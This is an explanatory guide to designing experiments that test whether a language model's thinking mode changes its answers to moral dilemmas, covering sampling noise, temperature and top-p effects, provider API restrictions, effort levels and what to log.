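# Sampling noise and decoding settings when testing whether reasoning changes a language model's value choices

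## What a reasoning-mode value experiment compares and where chance enters

Many current large language models have a setting that makes them write out their reasoning before they answer. A reasoning-mode value experiment compares a model's answers with this setting on and off to test whether the extra reasoning changes its choices on moral or other value-laden questions, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley or which of two patients should get a kidney. Models generate text one fragment at a time and pick each fragment partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer on the next run even if the setting hasn't changed.

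The model runs in thinking mode when the switch is on and in non-thinking mode when it is off. In thinking mode, it generates a trace, the reasoning text that comes before the final answer. An item is one scenario or question that the experimenter gives the model in both modes. A sample is one complete, freshly generated response to an item, including any trace.

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, ran close to the basic form of the experiment. Madur wrote 100 scenarios, gave them to five models with the same prompt in both modes, took three samples per mode and compared the majority verdicts. Switching thinking on changed the majority verdict on 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and on 9% for Qwen3.5-397B. But verdicts also varied among the three samples within a single mode, on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios depending on the model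 and mode. The two counts measure different things, but they are close enough in size that attributing the changed verdicts to reasoning requires further work.

Madur kept the model constant and changed its reasoning setting. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) instead paired reasoning models with their nearest ordinary counterparts, such as DeepSeek R1 with DeepSeek V3, and prompted the two groups differently. A gap between DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3 could therefore come from their training or the prompts as easily as from the reasoning. Changing the setting on one model avoids the training problem, but the setting's effect varies by model. In Madur's thinking mode, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used an average of 33 reasoning tokens per call, while Qwen3.5 used 2,639. Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning could not be turned off completely, only set to "minimal".

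### How a model draws an answer

A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A decoder, the procedure that selects tokens, turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token and appends it to the text. The model then scores the whole vocabulary again, given the longer text. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out this loop in detail. If token i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, then

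p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probability of a token is therefore proportional to exp(score/T). A low temperature stretches the gaps between scores, so the leading token takes most of the probability. A high temperature squeezes the gaps and gives unlikely tokens more of a chance.

Hydari and Iqbal use an example vocabulary of four tokens with scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The table shows the tokens' probabilities at three temperatures, with a top-p cut-off of 0.9 also applied in the last column.

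| Token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 1, top-p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 | 0.649 |
| B | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 | 0.206 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 | 0.145 |
| D | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 | 0 |

Top-p sampling ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest leading group whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales those probabilities to sum to one. With p = 0.9 and T = 1, tokens A and B together reach only 0.839, so the decoder also keeps C and drops D. At T = 0.5, A and B already reach 0.956, so the decoder drops C as well. Because temperature affects which tokens top-p keeps, describing the sampling requires reporting both settings.

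Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens instead. With k = 2 and T = 1, only A and B would remain, with probabilities of 0.76 and 0.24. According to the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026), top-p was developed because a fixed k lets in gibberish when a few tokens hold most of the probability, and cuts off reasonable words when the probability is spread over many tokens.

Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, which is A here. Users request it by setting the temperature to 0. The formula would then divide by zero, so software treats 0 as a special case.

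The random numbers behind the draws come from a deterministic algorithm, and a seed sets its starting point. With the same seed, model, input, settings and hardware behaviour, the decoder repeats its draws exactly. Commercial services seldom guarantee all of these conditions. Hydari and Iqbal describe how a server processes one customer's request in a batch with others, which can shift the scores very slightly. If two tokens are nearly tied, this shift can change which one is chosen, even under greedy decoding, and everything after that token may change too. A shared seed also doesn't make the two modes comparable draw for draw, because thinking mode uses up random numbers on a trace that non-thinking mode doesn't write.

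The trace gives chance many more places to enter. The decoder samples its tokens just as it samples the answer, and each one becomes part of the text that the model scores next. In thinking mode, the probability of an answer is therefore an average over all the traces that the model might have written:

p(answer) = Σ p(trace) × p(answer given that trace)

Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) observed both parts of this product in *Think Before You Lie*, using dilemmas where honesty has a downside. They read the probability of each option directly from the model's scores. In one set of traces, the open model Gemma 3 27B always gave its final recommendation a probability above 0.9 once the trace was complete. But when they sampled five traces per dilemma at temperature 1, a large share of the answers that had first favoured deception became honest. Near-certainty at the end of one trace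 is therefore no evidence that the next trace will reach the same answer.

### Choice probability and mode difference

The experiment estimates the choice probability, which is the share of all possible samples in which the model picks a given option on an item, in a given mode and setting. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gave an early formal version called "action likelihood", the sum of the probabilities of every text that expresses the choice, however the model words it. These texts are too numerous to list, so the paper estimates the sum by sampling. If the model picks the option in k of N samples, the estimate is k/N.

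Write pᵢ(think) and pᵢ(non) for the choice probabilities on item i in the two modes. The mode difference for that item is

dᵢ = pᵢ(think) − pᵢ(non)

and the mode difference over n items is the average

D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked models to allocate a kidney to Patient A, who had no unhealthy habits, to Patient B, whose habits might have caused the illness, or at random. DeepSeek-v4-Pro chose Patient A in 32.8% of trials without thinking and 1.7% with thinking, a mode difference of about −0.31. Those percentages pool several versions of the scenario, so −0.31 corresponds to D, and the individual dᵢ may be quite unequal. If thinking raises the choice probability by 0.3 on half the items and lowers it by 0.3 on the other half, D is zero even though the probability changed on every item.

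A choice probability is specific to the exact wording of the prompt. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o about the trolley problem, first by name and then with the scenario written out, and the share of "yes" answers rose from 14% to 100%. Scherrer and colleagues put each scenario in six forms and averaged the results, which gives a choice probability for the scenario rather than for one wording. Either probability is valid, provided both modes get the same forms.

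The experimenter also has to decide what counts as an option. GPT-4o often refused the trolley question or discussed it without answering, and Himmelreich argues that researchers should analyse such responses rather than discard them. If the model refuses more often in one mode than in the other, a choice probability calculated only from clear answers describes a different selection of samples in each mode.

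### What one answer from each mode reveals

Himmelreich's trolley question also shows that a single answer is weak evidence. In 1,000 identical calls, GPT-4o answered "yes" to pulling the lever 30% of the time. GPT-4o has no thinking mode, so suppose a hypothetical model has one and chooses "yes" with probability 0.30 when not thinking. If an experimenter asks once in each mode and gets "yes" only with thinking, reasoning would appear to have changed the model's choice.

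If reasoning has no effect and the choice probability is 0.30 in both modes, this pair of answers has probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If reasoning doubles the choice probability to 0.60, the pair has probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. So even the pair that most suggests an effect is only twice as likely when the effect is very large as when there is none. Each answer is one draw from its own distribution, and we cannot distinguish a probability of 0.30 from one of 0.60 with a single draw.

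Studies still commonly collect a single answer per condition. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), a study of how context changes moral decisions, took one response per condition at each provider's default temperature and described this as a deterministic pass. Sampling at a default temperature above zero is not deterministic, so some of the variation that the study attributes to context may come from random sampling.

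How much harm this does depends on the items. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model answered opinion questions in the role of various personas, 50 times for each of 100 combinations of question and persona. In 57 of the combinations it gave the same answer every time, so one sample would have done nearly as well as 50. But nobody knows which items behave this way before sampling them repeatedly, and a dilemma chosen because it is hard seems less likely to be among them.

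### Noise and confounds

The gap that an experimenter measures between the modes has three parts:

measured gap = mode difference + confound + random error

Random error, or noise, arises because the model's answers are sampled at random. For N independent samples, the standard error of an estimated choice probability is √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the true probability. With p = 0.30, that is 0.46 for a single sample, 0.046 for 100 and 0.014 for 1,000. Noise shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so paying for more samples reduces it.

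A confound is anything other than reasoning that differs between the modes and affects the answers. Suppose non-thinking mode runs at temperature 1 and thinking mode at 0.5, and reasoning leaves the scores in the table above unchanged. The probability of token A is then 0.637 in non-thinking mode and 0.869 in thinking mode, a difference of 23 percentage points caused entirely by temperature. Collecting more samples would make the estimate of this difference more precise but would not remove it.

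Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found that accuracy on mathematics benchmarks varied from seed to seed, with standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points and the most variation on the smallest test sets. Averaging over ten runs cut this variation sharply. Even with results averaged over seeds, accuracy varied by up to 15% across temperatures and up to 8% across top-p values. The effects may differ in size for moral dilemmas, which mostly lack right answers, but the decoder works the same way on them.

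Like sampling settings, the date of a run can confound a comparison between modes. Himmelreich gave the same version of GPT-4o the same trolley prompt on two dates nine days apart, and the share of "yes" answers fell from 30% to 14%. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, since the standard error of the difference is about 4 points. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or servers. An experiment that ran one mode on the first date and the other on the second would have found a 16-point difference between modes even if reasoning had no effect.

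Differences in prompts can do the same. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models keep their preferences when one option gradually improves, and found GPT-5.4 models much more coherent with reasoning on. But the reasoning runs also used a prompt formatted for reasoning, so the prompt could account for some of the gain. Hosseini and colleagues used the same prompt in both modes, so a prompt difference can't explain their results.

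The experiment's design can address confounds by using the same prompt, temperature, top-p and other sampling settings in both modes, and by mixing their calls together over the same hours. Matching the sampling settings is not always possible, because some providers restrict them in thinking mode.

### What "the model's choice" can mean

When a model's answers vary, a claim like "the model chooses to pull the lever" can mean at least three things, and whether reasoning changed anything can depend on which one is meant.

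A model's choice may refer to its most likely option, which Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) call the leading response in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*. Madur's majority votes estimate this. The leading response is easy to report but coarse. It stays the same when the probability of a choice falls from 0.95 to 0.55, but reverses when the probability falls from 0.52 to 0.48. Greedy decoding does not reliably find the leading response, because it follows the most likely token at each step and produces a single trace, which may not end in the answer that most traces reach.

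Garcia-Lorite and Merino prefer to describe the whole distribution because a single response is one realisation of a random variable. With two options, the probability of choosing one of them gives the whole distribution. With three or more, the experimenter should look at the share of each option. In the kidney study, GPT-5.4-mini came closest to the human pattern overall, but an experimenter who tracked only Patient A would have missed that the model gave the kidney to Patient B in about 20% of trials, compared with 3.2% for people.

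The third reading concerns what a user receives under default settings, which is one draw from the provider's chosen configuration. If the defaults give the two modes different temperatures, that difference is part of what the user gets rather than a confound. An experiment at default settings can show that switching thinking on changes the answers people receive, but not that the reasoning caused the change.

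## Checking which sampling settings each mode allows

An experimenter can run both modes at the same temperature and top-p only if the provider allows it. Most experimenters use a commercial model through its API, which lets a program send requests and receive answers. A request can include a temperature and a top-p value, but not every API applies them. Some APIs reject an unsupported value with an error, usually code 400, so the experimenter finds out at once. Others ignore the value and return a normal answer. A researcher can then unknowingly report a temperature of 0 for both modes when one of them ran at a different temperature.

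Providers also differ in whether they let users turn reasoning off. Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason, with levels such as low, medium and high. On several of the strongest models, even the lowest level includes some reasoning.

### Rules by provider and model

The table gives the rules as of late 2026. "Free" means the experimenter can choose the value, and "fixed" means the provider chooses it.

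| Models | Can thinking be off? | Settings in non-thinking mode | Settings in thinking mode | If a request breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and other older models | Yes | Free | Temperature fixed | Error |
| Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Yes, with conditions | Fixed | Fixed | Error |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 | No | No such mode | Fixed | Error |
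| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Yes, at effort "none" | Free | Fixed | Send a test request |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No such mode | Fixed | Send a test request |
| Google: Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | No, lowest level is "minimal" | No such mode | Fixed | No error, no effect |
| Google: Gemini 4 Hydrogen | No, lowest level is "low" | No such mode | Fixed | No error, no effect |
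| DeepSeek: deepseek-flash | Yes | Temperature free, top-p fixed at 1.0 | Temperature fixed, top-p free from 0.95 to 1.0 | No error, no effect |
| DeepSeek: deepseek-v4-pro | Yes | Free | Fixed | No error, no effect |
| Alibaba: open-weight Qwen models with both modes | Yes | Free | Free | Depends on the software running the model |

Anthropic's API rejects non-default temperatures for its older models only when thinking is on, and for its newer models in both modes. A single request with thinking off and a temperature of 0.5 shows which rule applies to a model released between the two groups in the table, such as Claude Opus 4.7.

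Claude models differ in when and how thinking can be turned off. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide to the feature, Claude Sonnet 5 accepts the setting "disabled", while Haiku 5.5 accepts it only at high effort or below. Sonnet 5.5 rejects "disabled" but accepts "between_tools", which stops it from reasoning before it answers. If the request includes no tools (functions the model can call), the response then contains only text, so "between_tools" can serve as non-thinking mode for an ordinary moral question.

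If a request leaves out the thinking field, Claude Opus 4.8 runs without thinking and Claude Opus 5 runs with it. A script that relies on the default can therefore switch modes when the experimenter changes only the model's name.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from any GPT-6 request whose reasoning effort is not "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" level, so experimenters cannot set temperature or top-p on either model.

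Google has withdrawn temperature, top-p and top-k altogether, starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. These models ignore the settings, and Google says later generations will return an error instead. Firerun's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen Reaches Firebase AI Logic and Rejects Old Settings* (2026) reported that Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released on 12 November 2026, still ignored them when developers called it through Firebase AI Logic, Google's service for connecting apps to its models. Google applies the change to all later Gemini releases, so the larger Gemini 4 models, Argon and Carbon, should either ignore the settings or reject them. Of the five changes that the vendor EvoLink lists for the new Flash models, only the ignored sampling settings produce no error.

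Earlier Gemini 3 models accepted a temperature setting, but Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* warned that values below 1.0 could cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex reasoning tasks. An experimenter who lowered the temperature to make answers more repeatable could have impaired the reasoning the experiment was meant to study.

DeepSeek's rules are the most intricate. DeepSeek's *思考模式*, the Chinese version of its guide to thinking mode, explains that a temperature sent in thinking mode causes no error and has no effect. Top-p depends on the model:

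- On deepseek-flash, top-p works only in thinking mode. The API raises any value below 0.95 to 0.95. In non-thinking mode, top-p is always 1.0.
- On deepseek-v4-pro, top-p works only in non-thinking mode. In thinking mode it is 1.0, or 0.95 if the request enables tool calls.

Despite these restrictions, the experimenter can use the same top-p in both modes on both models by requesting 1.0 and enabling no tools. Adding a tool to collect answers from deepseek-v4-pro would change the thinking mode's top-p to 0.95 without notice, so the non-thinking runs would need 0.95 too.

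DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, an older English version of the guide, instead states that top-p has no effect in thinking mode on any model. An experimenter would design a deepseek-flash test differently depending on which version they followed, so it is worth saving a dated copy of the documentation used.

Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models, so anyone with enough hardware can run them and choose every setting in both modes. However, the model card for Qwen3, released in 2025, recommends different settings for the two modes: a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode, and a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8 in non-thinking mode. It also advises against greedy decoding in thinking mode because the model can repeat itself endlessly. Recommendations change between releases, so the experimenter should take them from the card of the exact model and report whether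 the runs followed them.

### Which comparisons remain possible

In the table, only the Qwen models allow fully matched decoding at a temperature the experimenter chooses. The other models fall into three cases.

**Settings adjustable in one mode only.** With the older Claude models, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and the two DeepSeek models, the experimenter can adjust the temperature in non-thinking mode but not in thinking mode. If the provider states its thinking temperature, the experimenter can run non-thinking mode at the same value. If it doesn't, the experimenter can run non-thinking mode at several temperatures and check whether the difference between modes persists at all of them. Leaving both modes at their default temperatures is a weaker option because the defaults may differ.

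In Claude Sonnet 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the sampling settings are fixed whether thinking is on or off. The experimenter can still compare the two modes and repeat each item as often as the budget allows. As with any comparison at default settings, this can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the provider may not have fixed both temperatures at the same value.

Reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 or the recent Gemini models, so a test can only compare less reasoning with more. GPT-6 Astra has five effort levels (low, medium, high, xhigh and max), according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Gemini 4 Hydrogen has four, from low to xhigh, according to Digital Matters' *Gemini 4 Hydrogen Is Generally Available* (2026).

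Comparing low effort with high effort tests whether additional reasoning changes the model's choices. Suppose a model's answer to a dilemma changes in the first few sentences of its trace, and the rest of the trace only supports the new answer. Low and high effort would then produce the same answer, even though reasoning had changed it. A null result therefore doesn't rule out a difference between some reasoning and none.

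Anthropic describes Claude's effort setting as controlling the work that goes into the whole response, including the visible text as well as the trace. If the model explains its answer before giving a verdict, high effort may therefore lengthen that explanation too. Asking for the verdict alone reduces this problem. Because effort can affect the visible text, an experimenter who compares thinking on with thinking off should also keep effort at the same level in both.

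Comparing two effort levels of Carbon is a cleaner substitute for the missing switch than comparing Carbon with Argon. Real Python's *Gemini 4 Carbon Explained* describes Carbon as Argon with more thinking, at the same price per token, but Google sells them as separate models, and their training may differ.

### Effort labels

An effort level's name can be a poor guide to how much the model reasons. Google Cloud's *Get started with Gemini 3* describes Gemini's "minimal" level as a "close-to-zero" thinking budget, so the model may still reason briefly. Madur's study had to use this level as the non-thinking condition for Gemini 3 Flash. If even a short trace changes some verdicts, this comparison understates the effect of reasoning. An experimenter should call such a condition "minimal thinking" and report it separately from models whose thinking was off.

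An API may also convert one level into another. The current DeepSeek API treats "minimal" as low and both "medium" and "xhigh" as high, so its only distinct levels are low, high and max. Any difference between medium and high results on DeepSeek is therefore noise, because both use the same setting.

These conversions change over time. According to the older DeepSeek guide, deepseek-v4-pro ran at high effort even when a request specified low, but this was due to change in early August 2026. A script meant to compare low and high effort could therefore have run both conditions at high effort in July, but at the intended levels in September.

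A gateway, a service that passes requests to several providers through one interface, can also convert settings. For Gemini 3 models, Vercel's gateway converts its shared effort setting to low if the user chooses "low" and to high otherwise, so an experimenter who asks for "minimal" gets high effort. Vercel also accepts Google's own thinking-level setting, which avoids this conversion if the model supports the requested level.

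Leaving the level unset is risky too. Gemini 3.8 Flash defaults to medium and Gemini 4 Hydrogen to high, as Firerun points out, so switching from one to the other changes the amount of reasoning even if the code doesn't change. Google sets the default to medium for Gemini 3.6 Flash and minimal for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. A study that ran both at their defaults would mix a difference between models with a difference in reasoning.

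### Adaptive thinking and whether a trace appeared

Turning thinking on doesn't guarantee that the model reasons. Recent Claude models use adaptive thinking, in which the model decides for each request whether to reason and for how long. Anthropic notes that the model may skip thinking for a simple request. A short moral question with an obvious answer may well count as simple, in which case the thinking-mode sample would contain no reasoning trace.

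To detect this, the experimenter should check whether the response contains a thinking block, the part of the API's output reserved for the trace. On most recent Claude models, the block's text is empty unless the request asks for a summary, so a script that searches for trace text would wrongly record that the model never reasoned. A second model writes the summary by condensing the trace, so the summary's length doesn't measure how long the model reasoned. The reported token counts are a better measure because the bill covers the full trace.

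Dropping thinking-mode samples that have no trace can create a mode difference where none exists. Suppose an experiment has 50 simple items, on which the model chooses an option with probability 0.9, and 50 hard items, on which it chooses the option with probability 0.5. Reasoning has no effect on these probabilities, and in thinking mode the model writes a trace only for the hard items. The average choice probability is 0.7 in both modes. If the experimenter keeps only the thinking-mode samples with traces, the thinking-mode average becomes 0.5. The apparent drop of 20 percentage points comes entirely from removing the simple items from one mode.

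The main analysis should therefore keep every sample in its assigned mode, whether or not a reasoning trace appeared. Clinical trials use the same rule, called intention-to-treat, when some patients don't take the drug they were given. This analysis measures how much turning thinking on changes the model's choices.

This analysis can make the effect of reasoning look small. Suppose a trace appears in 30% of thinking-mode samples and shifts the choice probability by 0.2 in those samples. The mode difference is then only 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Dividing 0.06 by 0.3 recovers the average effect where reasoning took place, but only if turning thinking on changes nothing when the model writes no trace. Readers need to know the share of samples with a trace, ideally for each item, to interpret the result. A mode difference near zero is good evidence against an effect of reasoning if traces appeared in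 95% of samples, but weak evidence if they appeared in 5%.

The experimenter can add a second analysis of only the items that nearly always produced a trace, using the same items in both modes. This comparison is fair to both modes but applies only to questions on which the model tends to reason. If the non-thinking runs can use the same effort level, the experimenter can also raise it, which can increase the share of traces.

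### Forced answers

Researchers often force a model to answer in a fixed format so that a program can count the choices. One method is to require the model to call a tool, such as "record_choice". On Claude, this can remove the reasoning that the experiment is meant to test. According to Anthropic, when a model with adaptive thinking accepts a forced tool call, the response begins with the call and has no thinking block. Claude Sonnet 5 and Haiku 5.5 are among the models that accept one. An experimenter who forces the call in both modes would in effect compare non-thinking mode with itself, and would probably conclude that reasoning makes no difference.

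Other Claude models prevent this mistake by returning an error. Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2 don't support forced tool calls with adaptive thinking, and neither does the older manual system, in which the user sets a budget of thinking tokens. It is safer in both modes to let the model answer in text and ask it to end with a label such as "A" or "B". The experimenter should then use the same rule in each mode to count responses without a label.

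Turning thinking off can affect the format of a model's responses. With thinking off, Claude Opus 5 sometimes writes a tool call as ordinary text or includes internal tags in its answer. Haiku 5.5 can skip a needed tool call if the request also asks for JSON output. A program that discards responses it can't read would then lose more samples from non-thinking mode, so the experimenter should report how many responses were unreadable in each mode.

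According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can call tools through the older Chat Completions interface only at reasoning effort "none". An experimenter who uses tools should run both modes through the newer Responses interface, so that the interface doesn't differ between them.

An experimenter can also force an answer by prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's reply, such as "My choice is option", and letting the model continue. Google's API returns an error for prefilled replies from Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite onward. Google recommends specifying the format in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's question, or using its structured output feature. Either can work here if the wording and format are identical at both effort levels.

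If the prompt asks the model to explain its thinking before choosing, the model may reason in its visible answer even in non-thinking mode, which reduces the difference between the modes. On some Claude models, a request for internal reasoning in the answer can also trigger a refusal. This refusal carries the category "reasoning_extraction", so the experimenter can distinguish it from a refusal on moral grounds.

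### Missing log-probabilities

Some APIs can return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to particular tokens. If the answer is a single letter, the experimenter can use these to get the choice probability from one request instead of hundreds. For example, a log-probability of −1.20 for "A" means a probability of exp(−1.20) = 0.30.

Log-probabilities are usually unavailable in thinking mode. OpenAI tells developers to remove them from GPT-6 requests, along with temperature and top-p, whenever reasoning effort is above "none". Even if an API supplied them, they would give the probability of a choice only for one particular reasoning trace, so estimating the overall choice probability in thinking mode would still take many complete samples.

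It's better to estimate how often the model picks each option by sampling in both modes than to compare log-probabilities from one mode with sampled answers from the other, because the two methods can disagree even when reasoning has no effect. For example, "A", "Option A" and "I would choose A" start with different tokens, and a log-probability for "A" misses the last two. Log-probabilities from non-thinking mode can still serve as a check. If "A" has a probability of 0.30 but appears in 60% of sampled answers, something is wrong with the answer format, the sampling settings or the program that reads the answers.

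### Testing whether a setting has any effect

Documentation can be out of date, and gateways may drop a setting before it reaches the model. A short test for each model, mode and access route takes little effort compared with the main experiment. The same steps work for temperature and top-p.

1. Send one request with the value planned for the experiment. An error settles the matter. A normal response shows only that the API accepted the request.
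2. Find a harmless prompt that gives varied short answers at the default setting in the mode under test, such as "Name an animal in one word". A moral dilemma that always gets the same answer is useless here, because lowering the temperature can't make it any more consistent.
3. Collect 100 answers at the lowest temperature that the API accepts and 100 at the highest, alternating between the two so that a change on the provider's side affects both equally.
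4. Compare how often the most common answer appears in each set. If the setting works, the share should be clearly higher at the low temperature.
5. Run the same test where the setting is known to work, such as GPT-6.1 Terra at effort "none". If the two sets look alike there too, the prompt is too weak to detect a change.

Suppose the most common animal makes up 40% of answers at the default temperature. If the API ignores a temperature of 0, the chance that the first 20 answers at that setting all name this animal is 0.4²⁰, or about one in 90 million. Twenty identical answers would therefore be convincing evidence that the setting works.

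Finding no difference is harder to interpret. With 100 answers in each set and a share near 40%, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or about 7 percentage points. If the observed difference is zero, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −14 to +14 percentage points. This rules out a setting that makes nearly all the answers agree, but a small effect could go unnoticed.

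Because greedy decoding on a shared server isn't fully repeatable, answers in thinking mode may still vary at temperature 0 even if the setting works. The experimenter should look for a clear rise in agreement rather than identical answers.

A provider may also change the requested value. A top-p of 0.1 should keep very few tokens, but deepseek-flash in thinking mode raises it to 0.95. A test of 0.1 against 1.0 would really compare 0.95 with 1.0, and the two sets of responses might look the same even though top-p has some effect. Researchers should therefore read a finding of no difference alongside the documentation.

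### What to log

Providers can change a model or its rules during an experiment. Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) reported Google's announcement that API requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash would go to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from 1 December 2026. Google Cloud had let users turn thinking off only for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Someone repeating an older experiment under the same model name could therefore get answers from a different model whose thinking can't be turned off.

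Saving the following for every sample makes such changes traceable:

- The model name in the request, the name in the response, and the date and time. OpenAI offers no dated version of GPT-6 Astra, so the time of the call is the best available record of which version answered.
- The provider, the interface and any gateway in between.
- The assigned mode, with the exact thinking and effort values in the request.
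- Temperature, top-p, top-k, penalties and seed as sent. If the request left a setting out, the log should record this instead of a presumed default.
- The full prompt, including the system prompt, tool definitions and output format.
- Whether the response contained a trace, and how many reasoning tokens the API reported.
- The complete raw response, the reason that generation stopped, and any error or refusal.

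The experimenter should also keep the results of the setting tests and repeat the tests at the end of a long run. If a temperature setting worked on the first day but no longer has an effect on the last day, the experimenter can use the dates in the log to find the samples taken between the two tests, which may need to be collected again.

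## Separating the effect of temperature from the effect of reasoning

If a model runs at different temperatures with and without reasoning, its answers can differ even when the reasoning has no effect. The size of this false difference is easy to calculate when the model answers with a single token, such as "A" or "B", but much harder to predict when the model writes a reasoning trace first, because temperature then affects every token of the trace as well as the answer.

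### False differences in one-token answers

Suppose the model can answer only A or B, and A's score is higher by d. The probability of choosing A is then

p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

The table applies this formula to a weak, a moderate and a strong preference for A.

| Setting | d = 0.4 | d = 1.2 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| T = 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Greedy decoding | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

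The model's preference is the same in every row of a column. If non-thinking mode ran at temperature 1 and thinking mode used greedy decoding, an experimenter would measure a difference of 0.40 between the modes on the first item even if the reasoning trace changed nothing. A mismatch between temperatures 1 and 0.7 matters less, because it can shift the probabilities in a one-token choice between two options by at most 8 percentage points.

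Temperature can't change which of the two options is more likely. Lowering it moves the choice probability away from 0.5, and raising it moves the probability towards 0.5. The effect on an average over items therefore depends on which option the model favors on each item. If the model chooses the first option with probability 0.6 on half the items and 0.4 on the other half at temperature 1, switching to greedy decoding moves every item by 40 points but leaves the average at 0.5. If the probability is 0.6 on every item, the average rises by 40 points.

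Real models follow the formula closely when the answer is one token. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) used token scores to calculate how results on a moral questionnaire should vary with temperature, then checked the calculation against 50 samples at each of three temperatures. The two agreed well. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) instead estimated the temperature from sampled answers. With the temperature set to 1, the estimate was 1.00 for a Nemotron model and 0.90 for a Qwen model.

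### How top-p can erase an option

A top-p cut-off can remove the less likely option. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.85 and B a probability of 0.15. With top-p at 0.8, A reaches the cut-off by itself, so the decoder drops B. With top-p at 0.95, A falls short of the cut-off, so B keeps its 15%. Running one mode at 0.8 and the other at 0.95 would produce a false difference of 15 points, and an experimenter might conclude that the model never chooses B in one of the modes because of the mode itself.

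The decoder applies temperature first, then top-k and finally top-p, as *DoubtLess* (2026) describes, so a temperature below 1 makes it easier for the leading option to reach the top-p cut-off alone, which excludes all other options. Qwen3's recommended settings for non-thinking mode are a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8. Under these settings, a one-token answer is never an option that the model would choose less than about 27% of the time at temperature 1 without a cut-off. Under the settings recommended for thinking mode, a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, this threshold would be about 15%.

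If the top-p cutoff excludes an option, drawing more samples won't recover it. When an option never appears in one mode, the experimenter should check the top-p value before attributing its absence to the model's values.

### Why the formula fails in thinking mode

In thinking mode, temperature affects which line of reasoning the model follows, which in turn affects the answer. In a simplified trolley problem, suppose the model's reasoning trace opens with either the outcomes or the rules, and the model then decides whether to pull the lever. At temperature 1, it opens with outcomes 60% of the time. It pulls the lever in 55% of the traces that open with outcomes and 10% of those that open with rules.

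Dividing the scores by T is the same as raising each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. If the opening and the decision are one token each, the probabilities are as follows.

| Setting | Opens with outcomes | Pulls after outcomes | Pulls after rules | Pulls overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| T = 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
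| Greedy decoding | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

At temperature 1, the model usually leaves the lever alone. At 0.25 it usually pulls the lever, and under greedy decoding it always does. Lowering the temperature has reversed the most common choice, which can't happen with a one-token answer between two options. It makes the more common opening to the response more likely, regardless of the decisions that follow from it.

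*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that lowering the temperature at each token is different from favouring the most likely complete texts. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) gives an example in which a low temperature makes the model guess an answer instead of planning, because guessing is the more likely first step. An experimenter therefore can't use the one-token formula to correct thinking-mode results for temperature.

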